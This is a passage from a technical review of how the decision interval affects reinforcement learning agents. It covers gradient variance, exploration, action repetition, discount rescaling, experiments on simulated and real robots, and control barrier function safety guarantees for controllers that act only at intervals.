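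The theorem applies to the simplest estimator. Practical methods reduce the variance by subtracting an expected return and crediting each action only with the rewards that follow it. Park and colleagues argue that the variance is still likely to explode if the learning rate and the amount of data per update stay the same. They measured the variance for untrained policies on eight simulated robot tasks. It grew when the time between decisions was short, both for the simplest method and for PPO, a widely used policy gradient method that includes several such refinements.

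### Why random actions explore less

Reducing PPO's learning rate in proportion to δ did not solve the problem at the shortest intervals. Park and colleagues suggest that poor exploration may be the reason. An agent that doesn't yet know what works has to try actions at random, and independent random actions tend to cancel out when each one is very short.

Their example is an agent that moves left or right at a speed of 1, choosing its direction at random at every step. It gets a reward only if it is at least 1 unit from its starting point after two seconds. If each step lasts δ seconds, the agent takes 2/δ independent steps of length δ, so its typical distance from the start is √(2δ). It earns the reward in about 4 percent of runs with 100 ms steps, about 0.2 percent with 50 ms steps, and about one in a trillion with 10 ms steps. With shorter steps, the agent moves just as fast but changes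 direction more often, so more of its movement cancels out.

Q-learning agents often explore by taking a random action with a small probability ε at each step and otherwise taking the action with the highest estimated value. Tallec and colleagues prove that this randomness averages out as the time between decisions, δ, approaches zero. The system then moves as if the agent were applying a fixed mixture of the highest-valued action and the average random action. For example, if ε is 0.1 and random steering to the left and right cancels out, a vehicle follows the highest-valued steering action at about 90 percent of its usual strength.

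The usual remedy is exploration noise that stays correlated for a set time, measured in seconds rather than steps. If the agent is exploring to the left now, it will probably still be doing so a few milliseconds later. This also makes its movements smoother. Drawing a new random action at a very high rate makes control irregular and may be impractical on real machines, as *Deterministic Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Time and State* (2025) points out.

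Holding each random action for longer has a similar effect. *An Analysis of Frame-skipping in Reinforcement Learning* (Kalyanakrishnan, Bhatt and colleagues, 2021) tested this with a defender in simulated soccer that chose between moves such as marking a player and going to the ball. Choosing at random, the defender prevented a goal in 10 percent of episodes when it chose at every step and in 15 percent when it kept each choice for 128 steps. Episodes averaged about 100 steps, so a defender that kept its choices for 128 steps often made the same move for the whole episode.

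### What an agent loses by acting less often

An agent can avoid much of this trouble by deciding less often, either by choosing actions at a fixed, longer interval or by keeping an action until the state has changed enough, as Park and colleagues propose. But it can't react to what happens while it repeats an action.

Metelli, Mazzolini and colleagues (2020), in *Control Frequency Adaptation via Action Persistence in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, bound this loss for an agent that holds every action for k steps. Compared with running the same policy at every step, the agent loses at most:

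γ(1−γ^(k−1)) / ((1−γ)(1−γ^k)) · D

Here, γ is the discount per original step, and D measures how much it matters, on average, whether the next action is a fresh choice or a repeat. The fraction is zero for k = 1. With γ = 0.99, it rises to about 50 for k = 2 and 80 for k = 5, and it never exceeds 99.

Under further conditions, Metelli and colleagues show that D grows with the distance the state can move in one step, with how sharply the policy changes its action from one state to the next, and with the policy's randomness. Repeating an action therefore reduces performance only slightly in a slow system whose best action changes gradually.

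These conditions are very strict. One of them requires γ·(L+1) to be less than 1, where L limits how much one step can multiply the distance between two similar situations. In a physical system with short steps, that distance barely changes, so L is close to 1 and γ would have to be below about 0.5. Most agents use discount factors much closer to 1. Without such conditions, the bound can be useless even for k = 2, because it can exceed the largest possible loss. The bound helps explain which systems tolerate repetition, but it can't be used to certify a particular decision rate.

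Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues use a simpler measure, the price of inertia. This is the most an agent can lose, in any state and with any action, by performing the action twice instead of once before it returns to optimal behavior. If the price of inertia is Δ, the best policy that repeats every action k times is worse than the best unrestricted policy by at most:

Δ·(1−γ^(k−1)) / ((1−γ)(1−γ^k))

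They also prove that this bound is tight, meaning that for any Δ, any γ < 1 and any k ≥ 2, some task has exactly this loss.

Shorter original steps usually reduce the loss from repeating an action, for the same reason that they bring the values of different actions closer together. If choosing well earns 1 more unit of reward per second than choosing badly, repeating a bad action for another 2 ms loses only about 0.002 units. But an agent at the edge of a cliff can lose everything by taking one more step forward, however short the step is.

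### When repeating actions helps

Repetition reduces the loss from estimation errors because the agent makes fewer choices based on them. If the learned action values are wrong by at most ε, this loss is at most 2εγ^k/(1−γ^k), which falls as k rises. The table below adds this bound to the loss from repetition for γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.02, using two made-up values for the price of inertia.

| Steps per action | Limit on loss from errors | Limit on total loss, Δ = 0.01 | Limit on total loss, Δ = 0.1 |
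|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.96 | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| 2 | 1.97 | 2.47 | 7.00 |
| 5 | 0.78 | 1.58 | 8.82 |
| 10 | 0.38 | 1.28 | 9.42 |

Longer repetition lowers the limit if a single extra repeat does little harm and raises it if the repeat does a lot. The effect reverses where Δ is about twice ε. If ε is the same for every k, an intermediate k is never best by this measure, although in practice one often is.

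Metelli and colleagues trained agents on the same data with different values of k, the number of steps each action lasts. In a task of balancing a pole on a cart, the average return was 170 when each action lasted one step, 240 when it lasted four, and 10 when it lasted eight. In a simulated lunar landing, the return was −166 with one step, 2 with eight, and −123 with 32. A worst-case bound based on one extra repeat doesn't capture the point at which the pole falls over before the agent can act again.

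The best decision frequency also depends on the amount of data. On a trading task built from real market prices, Metelli and colleagues found that repeating each action for two, four or eight steps worked better than choosing a new action at every step when there were 50 or fewer recorded runs. With more data, choosing at every step worked best. This fits the idea that frequent decisions offer more control but take more data to learn.

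Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues tested action repetition in a simulated grid where the agent loses 1 point per step and more if it enters a pit, and where its moves sometimes go in a random direction. They calculated the best policy for one step per action and for three. The two policies differ mainly near the pits, which are harder to avoid with three steps per action. Raising the penalty for the pits increased the loss from repeating actions, and the best achievable performance always fell as the agent repeated actions for longer. However, an agent that had to learn from experience and could not tell some neighboring squares apart did best when it repeated its actions.

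### Measuring often or measuring many runs

Estimating how good a finished policy is involves a similar trade-off. Zhang, Kirschner and colleagues (2022), in *Managing Temporal Resolution in Continuous Value Estimation*, assume that the experimenter can take only B measurements in total. Measuring more often within each run makes the estimate for that run more accurate but leaves fewer runs to average over.

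They derive the exact error for linear systems with random disturbances and a cost that is quadratic in the state. In the simplest case, where the state drifts randomly with a noise strength of 1, the mean squared error is approximately:

T²h²/4 + T⁵/(3hB)

T is the duration of a run and h is the time between measurements. The approximation error, T²h²/4, comes from replacing a continuous cost with a sum of separate measurements. The statistical error, T⁵/(3hB), comes from having a limited number of runs. The interval that minimizes the sum of the two errors is about T·(2/(3B))^(1/3).

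For 10-second runs and 10,000 measurements in total, the best interval between measurements is about 0.4 seconds, which allows roughly 400 runs of 25 measurements each. With 10 million measurements, the best interval falls to about 40 ms, so a thousand times as much data makes it only ten times shorter.

Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in eight simulated nonlinear systems, where one interval clearly gave the lowest error. That interval generally shortened as the amount of data grew, except in the system with a cart balancing a double pendulum. In these tests the policy always acted every millisecond and only the recording interval changed, so the results show how often to measure an agent but don't directly show how often it should act.

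The formula also assumes that the cost changes gradually. The best interval for estimating the average return could therefore be much too long to detect brief safety violations.

### Learning to avoid rare and delayed harm

None of these papers tests whether agents with short decision intervals are worse at learning to avoid rare accidents. The following is an inference from their results and uses invented numbers.

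Suppose a risky action causes one accident for every 1,000 seconds the agent spends on it. The accident carries a penalty of 100 and happens two seconds after the decision that caused it, so the penalty has a discounted weight of 0.67.

| Decision interval | Chance that one risky decision causes an accident | Decisions between cause and accident | Expected loss from one risky decision |
|---|---|---|---|
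| 50 ms | 1 in 20,000 | 40 | 0.0034 |
| 2 ms | 1 in 500,000 | 1,000 | 0.00013 |

The discount is correct in both rows, so the agent's objective gives the accident the same weight in each. But the agent with the shorter interval has to detect a much smaller effect and find the accident's cause among many more decisions. Any immediate benefit of the risky action also shrinks with δ, but the agent observes that benefit every time and the accident only rarely. It may therefore learn to prefer the risky action long before it has enough data to detect the danger.

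Rare accidents also make policy gradients noisier. If one run in 1,000 ends in an accident that lowers the return by 100, these accidents alone add about 10 to the variance of the return. If they come from randomness in the environment and don't depend on the agent's random choices, c in Park and colleagues' theorem is at least 10. For the same 10-second run, the minimum variance in their formula would then be 8,000 with a decision every 50 ms and 200,000 with one every 2 ms.

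Weak exploration could hide the problem during training. An agent that stays close to its usual path will have few accidents but learn little about nearby hazards. Its low accident rate in training would then be poor evidence that it will be safe if a disturbance later pushes it off that path.

Dividing the advantage by δ should help with harm that builds up gradually, but it is less clear that it helps with collisions and falls, where the value can drop suddenly. A car that travels at 20 metres per second and decides every 2 ms moves 4 centimetres between decisions. If there is a last point at which braking can still prevent a crash, the car makes its decisive choice within the final 4 centimetres before that point. Every earlier decision to keep going looks almost harmless if the policy would brake at the next step anyway. The guarantees of Blanchet and colleagues assume smooth value functions,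 so they may not cover this kind of danger.

Making decisions less often would make it easier for the agent to learn what caused an accident but could leave it unable to react in time. Metelli and colleagues suggest starting with a low decision rate, so that the agent learns a fairly good policy from little data, and raising the rate later to refine it. The refined policy would need new safety tests at the higher rate, since the agent could lose some of its caution while learning from weaker evidence.

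## Experiments that train agents at different decision rates

Researchers can train a new agent at each decision rate to test whether learning gets harder at short decision intervals. But a shorter interval also shortens the planning horizon in seconds if the discount factor is fixed, and it shortens the agent's total practice time if the number of training steps is fixed.

The amount of experience used for each update also matters. PPO learns from a batch of new steps and then discards it, while Q-learning methods usually reuse past steps from a replay buffer. A batch or buffer with a fixed number of steps covers less physical time when the steps are shorter. The table shows what the main experiments kept constant in physical time.

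| Experiment | Decision intervals | Planning horizon | Total practice time | Time covered by a batch or buffer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning methods, Tallec and colleagues | 0.5 to 50 ms | constant | constant | shorter at short intervals |
| Pendulum, *Truly Deterministic Policy Optimization* | 2, 10 and 50 ms | constant | constant | constant |
| PPO with default settings, Farrahi and Mahmood | 4 to 64 ms | shorter at short intervals | constant | shorter at short intervals |
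| PPO with adjusted settings, Farrahi and Mahmood | 4 to 64 ms | shorter below 16 ms | constant | constant |
| Detonation engine, Holme and colleagues | 0.25 to 8 time units | constant | shorter at short intervals | shorter at short intervals |

The pendulum experiment comes closest to changing the decision rate alone.

### Q-learning methods at short intervals

Tallec and colleagues compared Deep Advantage Updating with two standard methods that learn Q-values: DQN, which chooses from a fixed list of actions, and DDPG, which handles continuous actions by training a second network to find the action with the highest Q-value. The tasks were swinging up a pendulum, balancing a pole on a cart, and moving three simulated robots: a two-legged walker, a four-legged "ant" and a "half-cheetah". The time between decisions ranged from 0.5 to 10 ms for the pendulum and cart, 1 to 10 ms for the walker,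 and 2 to 50 ms for the ant and half-cheetah. They ran each setting five times and used a discount of 0.8 per second throughout, which gives a horizon of about 4.5 seconds.

As the interval between decisions got shorter, DDPG's performance fell on the ant and the half-cheetah, and its results on the pendulum became more variable. Deep Advantage Updating worked reasonably well at every interval on the pendulum, the walker and the ant, but its results on the half-cheetah still depended on the interval. Tallec and colleagues suspect that the half-cheetah's value function has sudden jumps, because the robot can settle into quite different ways of moving, such as sliding on its back. The pole-balancing results were too noisy to interpret.

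The horizon was the same at every interval, so it can't explain DDPG's decline. Too few updates can't explain it either, because the agents made 50 updates for every 2,560 steps, which gave them 25 times as many updates per simulated second at 2 ms as at 50 ms.

The replay buffer held a million steps, so it covered almost 14 hours of experience at 50 ms but only 33 minutes at 2 ms. But Deep Advantage Updating performed much better with a buffer of the same size. Rescaling DDPG's rewards and learning rates as well as its discount gave slightly worse results than rescaling the discount alone.

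### A pendulum at 20, 100 and 500 decisions per second

*Truly Deterministic Policy Optimization* trains agents to bring a pendulum upright within 10 seconds. The agents decide 20, 100 or 500 times per second, with discount factors of 0.99, 0.998 and 0.9996 respectively, so the horizon is always 5 seconds. Each agent trains for 20,000 episodes of 10 seconds, or about 56 hours of simulated time. Batch and buffer sizes are proportional to the decision rate, so they cover the same amount of simulated time at every rate.

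The paper tests PPO, its predecessor TRPO, and TD3, an improved version of DDPG. All three did worse at higher decision rates. Performance fell most for PPO and TRPO, although Tallec and colleagues had suggested that such methods might be insensitive to the decision interval in some setups. The paper attributes the decline to noisier gradient estimates, which fits the theorem of Park and colleagues. The remaining settings, including the learning rates, stayed at their defaults, so better tuning might have reduced the decline.

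The same paper shows that agents can learn at much higher decision rates with a different method. In one task, a simulated robot leg falls from a height and has to land and stand still. The agent controlling the leg makes 4,000 decisions per second, so a two-second episode contains 8,000 decisions. PPO, TRPO, DDPG and TD3 all failed to learn this task, while the paper's own method succeeded.

That method resets the simulator to a state from an earlier episode, changes one action, and measures how the return changes, rather than adding random noise to every action. In a simulator without randomness, the whole difference comes from that action, so even a very brief action gives a usable signal. But the experimenter must be able to restore earlier states exactly, which is rarely possible on a real machine. Still, after training in a noisier simulation, the policy controlled a real leg through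 a drop at 4,000 hertz. The leg experiments used a single rate, so they don't show how much the rate matters.

### An intermediate rate for playing the piano

*RoboPianist* (Zakka, Wu and colleagues, 2023) trains two simulated hands to play piano pieces. The agent chooses target joint angles, and a low-level controller turns these into motor forces 500 times per second. The learning algorithm is DroQ, a variant of the widely used SAC. The agent's score combines how many of the right keys it presses with how well it avoids the wrong ones. Choosing actions 20 times per second gave better scores than choosing them 10 or 100 times per second.

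There are good reasons for an intermediate decision rate to work best. The agent receives the music as a list of the keys that should be down at each step, so at 10 hertz each note can be timed only to the nearest tenth of a second. At 100 hertz, the same piece contains five times as many decisions as at 20 hertz, which makes credit assignment harder.

The decision rate also affects how far ahead the agent can see the upcoming notes. The agent sees a fixed number of future steps, and ten steps last half a second at 20 hertz but a tenth of a second at 100 hertz. An experimenter who raises the rate therefore also has to show the agent more steps, or it will have less time to move its hands into position. Rescaling the discount factor does not lengthen the agent's view.

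### Setting PPO's batch size from the interval

In *Reducing the Cost of Cycle-Time Tuning for Real-World Policy Optimization*, Farrahi and Mahmood ask whether engineers have to retune a learning algorithm whenever they change the interval between an agent's decisions, which they call the cycle time. Their main simulated task is Reacher, in which an arm with two joints moves its fingertip to a target. The physics step is always 2 ms, and each action lasts for 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 steps. Changing the physics step instead could make the arm respond differently to the same actions.

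The experiment trained PPO 30 times at each decision interval, for 5.6 hours of simulated time per run. The default settings worked well at 16 ms. At 4 ms the agent failed to learn the task, and at 64 ms it learned slowly.

Farrahi and Mahmood then searched for the best batch size at each interval and found 1,000 steps at 64 ms, 2,000 at 32 ms, 4,000 at 16 ms and 8,000 at 8 ms, each of which covers 64 seconds. At 4 ms the best size was also 8,000 steps, or 32 seconds, but this was the largest size they tried. PPO apparently needs a certain duration of experience per update on this task, rather than a certain number of steps.

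Their rules start from settings that work at some interval δ₀ and convert them to a new interval δ:

- batch size: b = b₀·δ₀/δ
- minibatch size: m = m₀·δ₀/δ
- discount factor: γ = the smaller of γ₀ and γ₀^(δ/δ₀)
- trace parameter: λ = the smaller of λ₀ and λ₀^(δ/δ₀)

A minibatch is the part of the batch that PPO uses for a single update. The trace parameter λ controls how far ahead PPO uses observed rewards before relying on its own value estimates. Shortening the interval between decisions from 16 to 4 ms increases the batch from 2,000 to 8,000 steps and the minibatch from 50 to 200, but leaves γ at 0.99 and λ at 0.95. Lengthening it from 16 to 64 ms reduces the batch to 500 steps, γ to 0.96 and λ to 0.81.

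With these rules, PPO learned at every interval on Reacher and on a simulated double pendulum, where the default settings had again failed at 4 ms.

The rules rescale the discount only when the interval gets longer. Farrahi and Mahmood first tried rescaling it in both directions, but this reduced performance at short intervals, perhaps because the gradient estimates became noisier. The rules therefore keep the horizon at 1.6 seconds for intervals of 16 ms or more, but the horizon falls to 0.4 seconds at 4 ms.

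That trade-off could be a problem for safety. An engineer who follows the rules when shortening the decision interval from 16 to 4 ms may get an agent that earns good returns but looks only a quarter as far ahead. The shorter horizon does little harm in Reacher, because the arm can reach its target quickly, but it could matter a great deal for a vehicle that needs two seconds to stop.

Farrahi and Mahmood also trained PPO on a real robot arm, with five runs of 100 minutes per setting. The default settings worked well at an interval of 40 ms but much worse at 10 ms. Increasing the batch from 400 to 1,600 steps and the minibatch from 10 to 40 restored performance at 10 ms. Both versions at 10 ms used a discount of 0.99 and therefore had a horizon of one second, so the difference between them came from the amount of data per update.

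### Separating the horizon from the rate with SAC

Farrahi and Mahmood's experiments with SAC give the clearest evidence on the planning horizon. SAC learns Q-values from a replay buffer and rewards the policy for keeping its actions varied. On Reacher, Farrahi and Mahmood tried 12 discount factors at each decision interval. The last column converts the best discount factor into physical time using δ/(1−γ).

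| Decision interval | Best discount factor | Horizon in physical time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 ms | 0.961 | 0.10 s |
| 8 ms | 0.923 | 0.10 s |
| 16 ms | 0.851 | 0.11 s |
| 32 ms | 0.851 | 0.21 s |
| 64 ms | 0.851 | 0.43 s |

At decision intervals from 4 to 16 ms, the best horizon stayed at about a tenth of a second even though the best discount factor changed, as expected if the task determines how far ahead the agent needs to look. The pattern does not hold at longer intervals, where a tenth of a second is only about two or three decisions.

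Rescaling the default discount made SAC more sensitive to the interval because the default horizon was already too long. At 16 ms, the default discount of 0.99 gives a horizon of 1.6 seconds, about 15 times as long as the best one for Reacher. Rescaling kept the horizon at 1.6 seconds at 4 ms, while leaving the discount at 0.99 cut it to 0.4 seconds, which happened to be closer to the best value.

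The double pendulum showed the opposite pattern. Its best discount at 16 ms was 0.9987, a horizon of about 12 seconds. Leaving the discount at 0.99 made the agent's horizon far too short and badly hurt its performance at 4 and 8 ms. An experiment that doesn't scale the discount with the interval can therefore make a short interval look better or worse than it is, depending on whether the original horizon was too long or too short for the task.

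On the real arm, SAC worked best with an interval of 40 ms and a discount of 0.9227, which gives a horizon of 0.52 seconds. Farrahi and Mahmood then tripled the interval to 120 ms and trained with three discounts, with ten 33-minute runs for each.

| Discount factor at 120 ms | Horizon | Performance compared with the best at 40 ms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 12 s | clearly worse |
| 0.9227 | 1.6 s | somewhat better than with 0.99 |
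| 0.786 | 0.56 s | almost as good |

All three rows use the same interval, so the differences between them come from the horizon. The agent in the last row has almost the same horizon as the best agent at 40 ms, so comparing the two nearly isolates the effect of the rate. On this task, tripling the interval reduced performance only slightly once the horizon was right. An engineer who had tried only the default discount would probably have concluded that 120 ms was too slow for the robot.

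### A detonation engine with a fixed horizon

Holme and colleagues trained PPO agents to switch a simulated detonation engine between patterns of one, two, three and four combustion waves. The agent sets the fuel pressure in 16 segments around the ring. They kept the planning horizon at 10 time units for every decision interval, so γ ranged from 0.975 at the shortest interval to 0.2 at the longest. Fixing the horizon worked better than using the same γ for every interval. They did five training runs for each combination of decision interval and target pattern.

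When the segments stayed in place, the agents succeeded in 71 percent of tests with 0.25 time units between decisions and in 64 percent with 0.5. Success fell to 8 percent at an interval of 1 and to almost zero at longer intervals. The speed of the waves explains much of this decline. A wave takes about 3.7 time units to circle the chamber, so it crosses one segment in about 0.23. With an interval of 0.25, it moves roughly one segment between decisions. With an interval of 1, it moves more than four, so the pressure pattern the agent chose no longer lines up with the waves, and no discount factor can correct that.

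Short intervals let the agent follow the waves, but they make credit assignment harder. The wave pattern can change about 25 times more slowly than the waves rotate, so the agent has to make many decisions before it sees the result. Keeping the horizon fixed in time doesn't remove this problem, because the horizon contains 40 decisions at an interval of 0.25, compared with 10 at an interval of 1.

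Holme and colleagues avoided the conflict by letting the pressure pattern rotate with the waves between decisions, so the agent only has to choose slow changes to the pattern. Success rates ranged from 73 to 100 percent across all six intervals, with 100 percent at intervals of 1 and 4. How often an agent needs to decide therefore depends partly on what happens to its action between decisions. For now this works only in simulation, because even a simple rotating pattern would require each injector to switch about 45,000 times per second.

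The agents also controlled a simpler version of the engine with the same fuel pressure everywhere. Holme and colleagues chose an interval of 10 time units and a horizon of 100 for this version because preliminary runs with shorter intervals had been less reliable.

Some of the difficulty at short intervals may come from too little data rather than from credit assignment. Every agent with a segmented ring trained for 800,000 steps, which is 400 episodes at an interval of 0.25 and 12,800 episodes at an interval of 8. With the rotating pattern, the agents at the shortest interval were still improving when training stopped. Each batch of 2,048 steps covered about one episode at the shortest interval and 33 at the longest. Farrahi and Mahmood's rule would have made the batches 32 times larger at the shortest interval than at the longest.

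### Training with irregular intervals

Nguyen (2026), in *Decoupled Continuous-Time Reinforcement Learning via Hamiltonian Flow*, trains agents whose decision interval varies within each episode. In four tasks, the agent controls a simulated body that walks or runs, such as a cheetah that acts every 2 to 30 ms or a humanoid that acts every 10 to 40 ms. In a fifth task, the agent trades shares at intervals of several minutes.

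The method, called CT-SAC, discounts each step according to its actual length u, with γ = e^(−βu). Like Deep Advantage Updating, it learns how much better or worse an action is per unit of time. In its simplest form, the estimate is:

q = (e^(−βu)·V(next state) − V(current state)) / u + r

CT-SAC then adjusts the value of the current state by a small amount that depends on the q-values of the available actions. Nguyen's error bound for a refined version of the q estimate includes the error in V divided by u, so shorter steps require a more accurate V.

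Nguyen tuned each method separately and trained it 12 times per task. On the humanoid task, CT-SAC reached a return of 387, compared with 73 for ordinary SAC and 2 for TD3. Even with its third-best settings, CT-SAC outperformed all seven other methods with their best settings on every task.

A continuous-time formulation alone was not enough to beat ordinary SAC, as two earlier continuous-time methods did worse on all four movement tasks. Multiplying SAC's rewards by the length of each step, as the rescaling rule suggests, didn't improve its results either.

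All the methods trained on the same mixture of intervals, so this experiment compares algorithms rather than decision rates. Nguyen also ran the trained policies at regular intervals, and CT-SAC again had the highest return on all four movement tasks. These results are encouraging for engineers who can't keep the interval constant, but a high average return doesn't rule out failures after unusually long steps.

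### Good returns without safety measurements

These experiments measured returns, success rates, completion times and accuracy. They didn't measure safety violations, so they can't show whether an agent trained at a new rate would stay within a safety limit.

A reward can also miss failures that a safety test should detect. With early versions of their reward, Holme and colleagues found policies that made the engine look regular at the end of each action while it behaved irregularly in between. Checking only a short period at the end of a long action also missed earlier instability. They solved this by measuring stability over the whole interval. A safety cost that the simulator records once per decision would likewise miss failures between recordings.

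*RoboPianist* (Zakka et al.) gives the same penalty whether an agent sounds one wrong key or several at once, because agents penalized for each wrong key became too cautious and hovered above the keyboard. This is sensible for learning the piano, but if the wrong keys were collisions, five at the same moment would lower the return by the same amount as one.

The small number of training runs is another limitation. If all five agents trained at a given decision interval stayed within a safety limit, the true share of unsafe agents at that interval could still be as high as 45 percent, at 95 percent confidence. If 30 agents all stayed within the limit, that upper bound would be about 10 percent.

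Farrahi and Mahmood's simulation setup would suit a proper safety comparison because its physics step is always 2 ms. An experimenter could check for violations at every physics step, whether the agent decides every 4 ms or every 64 ms, and then compare the total violation time in seconds across decision rates.

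## Safety guarantees for controllers that act only at intervals

Control engineers often try to rule out safety violations in advance with a mathematical proof, rather than measure them after training. Many of these proofs assume that the controller adjusts its action at every instant. A digital controller holds each action until its next decision, so the proof may not apply to it. Engineers can restore the guarantee, but doing so usually requires a model of the system, and most methods make the controller more cautious as the decision interval δ gets longer.

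### What a control barrier function guarantees

A control barrier function h gives every state a number that is positive inside the safe set, zero on its boundary and negative outside it. (*Safe Score Matching* uses the opposite sign.) Bahati, Ong and Ames (2023), in *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions*, give the usual condition on the controller, which in its simplest form is:

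dh/dt ≥ −α·h

Here α is a positive number. The condition lets h fall quickly far from the boundary, where h is large, but only slowly near the boundary, and does not let it fall at all on the boundary. If the condition holds at every moment, a system that starts in the safe set never leaves it. Unlike a limit on total safety cost, this does not allow even brief violations.

The condition can also protect a system from an unreliable policy. Brunke, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Practical Considerations for Discrete-Time Implementations …*, describe a safety filter that replaces the policy's proposed action with the closest action that meets the condition. The policy can be a neural network that nobody has verified computationally. But the filter needs a model of the system to predict how each action will change h.

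### When deciding too slowly causes a crash

Suppose a robot drives straight towards a wall and h is its distance x from the wall. With α = 5, the condition limits the robot's speed to 5x per second. If the robot continuously adjusts its speed to stay at this limit, it slows down as it approaches and never reaches the wall.

Now suppose the robot measures x, chooses a speed of 5x and holds it for δ seconds. It travels 5xδ, which leaves x(1−5δ). With δ = 0.1 seconds, it halves its distance to the wall at every step and stays safe. With δ = 0.25 seconds, it reaches the wall after 0.2 seconds and ends the step 0.25x beyond it. The longest safe interval is therefore 0.2 seconds.

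In both cases, the robot meets the condition when it decides but breaks it afterwards, because x shrinks while the speed stays the same. As Brunke and colleagues note, a filter that runs at intervals certifies only the first instant of each interval. Many real robots still use such filters successfully, especially at short intervals.

But a short interval isn't always enough. In some states the action has no immediate effect on dh/dt, so the filter accepts whatever the policy proposes. A continuous filter could correct an unsafe action an instant later, but a digital one applies it for a whole interval. Brunke and colleagues simulated a system based on flight data from a quadrotor, and it left the safe set even with a decision every millisecond. Their remedies, tested in simulation and on a real quadrotor, include relying more on a known safe backup policy near such states and redesigning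 the safe set so that the filter keeps its influence.

### When deciding too quickly causes a crash

A second hypothetical example has the opposite result. At every decision, the robot chooses a speed that will cover 40 percent of its remaining distance to the wall in one step. If commands took effect immediately, each step would leave 60 percent of that distance, so the robot would never reach the wall, whatever its decision rate. In this example, however, each command arrives 20 ms late. The robot starts at x = 1, and the command it is already carrying out was also computed at x = 1.

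| Decision rate | Distance after 1 step | After 2 steps | After 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per second | 0.6 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| 50 per second | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.04 |

At 10 decisions per second, the robot follows the old command for only the first fifth of each step, and it never reaches the wall. At 50 per second, the delay lasts a whole step, so the robot always carries out a command computed one step earlier. After two steps it is 0.2 from the wall, but its next movement is 40 percent of the earlier distance of 0.6, which is 0.24, so it hits the wall.

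The robot that decides more often also moves faster, because covering 40 percent per step means an initial speed of 4 per second at the lower rate and 20 per second at the higher one. If the engineer kept the speed at 4x per second, the robot would cover only 8 percent per step at the higher rate and would stay clear of the wall despite the delay. The danger comes from combining a fixed delay with a rule defined per step. An engineer could make this mistake by running a frozen policy at a higher rate when its actions specify how far to move.

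Another solution is to plan from the state the system will be in when the command takes effect. *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay* (2026) explains that checking safety only in the current state is not enough, because a new command has no effect until the delay has passed. In the example, the robot at x = 1 can predict that the command already under way will bring it to 0.6. If it then plans to cover 40 percent of 0.6, its distances at 50 decisions per second are 0.6, 0.36 and 0.22, and they stay positive.

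This prediction requires a known delay. *Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with Input Delays* (2020) makes the same assumption for controllers that hold each action until the next decision. *Predictive Control Barrier Functions for Discrete-Time Linear Systems with Unmodeled Delays* (2025) addresses delays missing from the model, but only for linear systems.

### Adding a margin for movement between decisions

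One way to restore the guarantee is to add a margin to the safety condition at each decision, so that the original condition still holds when the next decision is due. Breeden, Garg and Panagou compare several such margins in *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems* (2021). A simple margin is the product of the interval, the greatest speed at which the state can change, and a measure of how sensitive the condition is to that change.

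Suppose the robot in the wall example has a top speed of 1 metre per second. The margin then changes its speed limit from 5x to 5(x−δ), so it must stop δ metres from the wall. Here δ is the distance the robot could cover at top speed during one interval, which is 10 cm for a 100 ms interval and 1 cm for a 10 ms interval.

Breeden and colleagues also derive a tighter condition:

dh/dt ≥ −(κ/δ)·h + ½·M·δ

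The designer chooses κ between 0 and 1, and M limits how quickly dh/dt can fall while the action stays the same. If h₀ is the value of h at the decision, its value s seconds later is at least:

(1 − κs/δ)·h₀ + ½·M·s·(δ − s)

Neither term can be negative before the next decision, so the system stays safe throughout the interval. In the wall example, the speed is constant between decisions and M is zero. With κ = 1, the condition allows any speed up to x/δ. A speed of 5x therefore satisfies the condition if δ is at most 0.2 seconds, which matches the limit found above.

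The guarantee is useful only if the controller can always find an action that meets the condition. Breeden and colleagues prove that it can if

δ ≤ the smaller of κ/Γ and 2m/M

This requires the system to have some spare control, meaning that in every safe state, some action must keep dh/dt at least m above −Γ·h. For example, with κ = 1, Γ = 5 per second, m = 0.5 metres per second and M = 10 metres per second squared, the two limits are 0.2 and 0.1 seconds, so the controller must decide at least every 0.1 seconds.

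A margin puts part of the safe set off limits. Breeden and colleagues calculated this loss for a simulated wheeled robot that has to drive around an obstacle with a radius of 10 units. The table shows how much of the safe set each kind of margin can exclude, measured as a value of h.

| Decision interval | Exponential margin from earlier work | Simple margin | Margin based on M |
|---|---|---|---|
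| 0.1 | 1.2 × 10⁴² | 0.54 | 0.013 |
| 0.01 | 420 | 0.054 | 0.00013 |
| 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.0054 | 0.0000013 |

The loss from the last margin grows with the square of the interval, so deciding a tenth as often makes the loss a hundred times larger. The exponential margin is useless at an interval of 0.1 because it rules out far more than the whole region where the robot operates.

In simulations at that interval, the robot turned away from its target when it used the exponential or simple margin. In a second test, it had to pass through a corridor 0.3 units wide. Controllers with the margin based on M got through, and the others stopped. A longer decision interval can therefore prevent a controller from completing its task even if it stays safe.

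These proofs assume a known model, exact measurements and a fixed interval. *Robust Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* (Oruganti, Naghizadeh and Ahmed, 2023) allows for disturbances and measurement errors of limited size. The distance between the true state and the last estimate then has a limit of the form ε + δ·v, where ε is the largest measurement error, δ is the interval between decisions, and v is the system's greatest speed, including disturbances. If ε is 5 cm and v is 2 metres per second, the limit is 15 cm at an interval of 50 ms and 7 cm at 10 ms. Getting it below 5 cm requires more accurate sensors, however short the interval.

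For some systems, researchers can calculate the longest safe interval directly. *Control-Aware Separating Hyperplanes for Control Barrier Functions in Planar Navigation* (2026) does this for a robot that controls its acceleration and avoids obstacles moving at constant velocity. The limit depends on two parameters that determine how quickly the robot may approach an obstacle. If both are 5 per second, the limit is 0.124 seconds, and doubling both parameters halves it. The robot must also meet three safety conditions at the start of each interval. The proof does not cover obstacles that change speed between decisions.

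### Accepting a guarantee only at decision times

Some methods check only the state at the next decision. With a discrete-time barrier function, h must keep at least a certain share of its value from one decision to the next, so it stays positive at every decision. But *Safe Payload Transfer with Ship-Mounted Cranes* (2025) notes that the system can briefly leave the safe set between decisions. The paper instead builds on *Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* (2024), which adds a margin to the check at decision times so that the system also stays safe between them.

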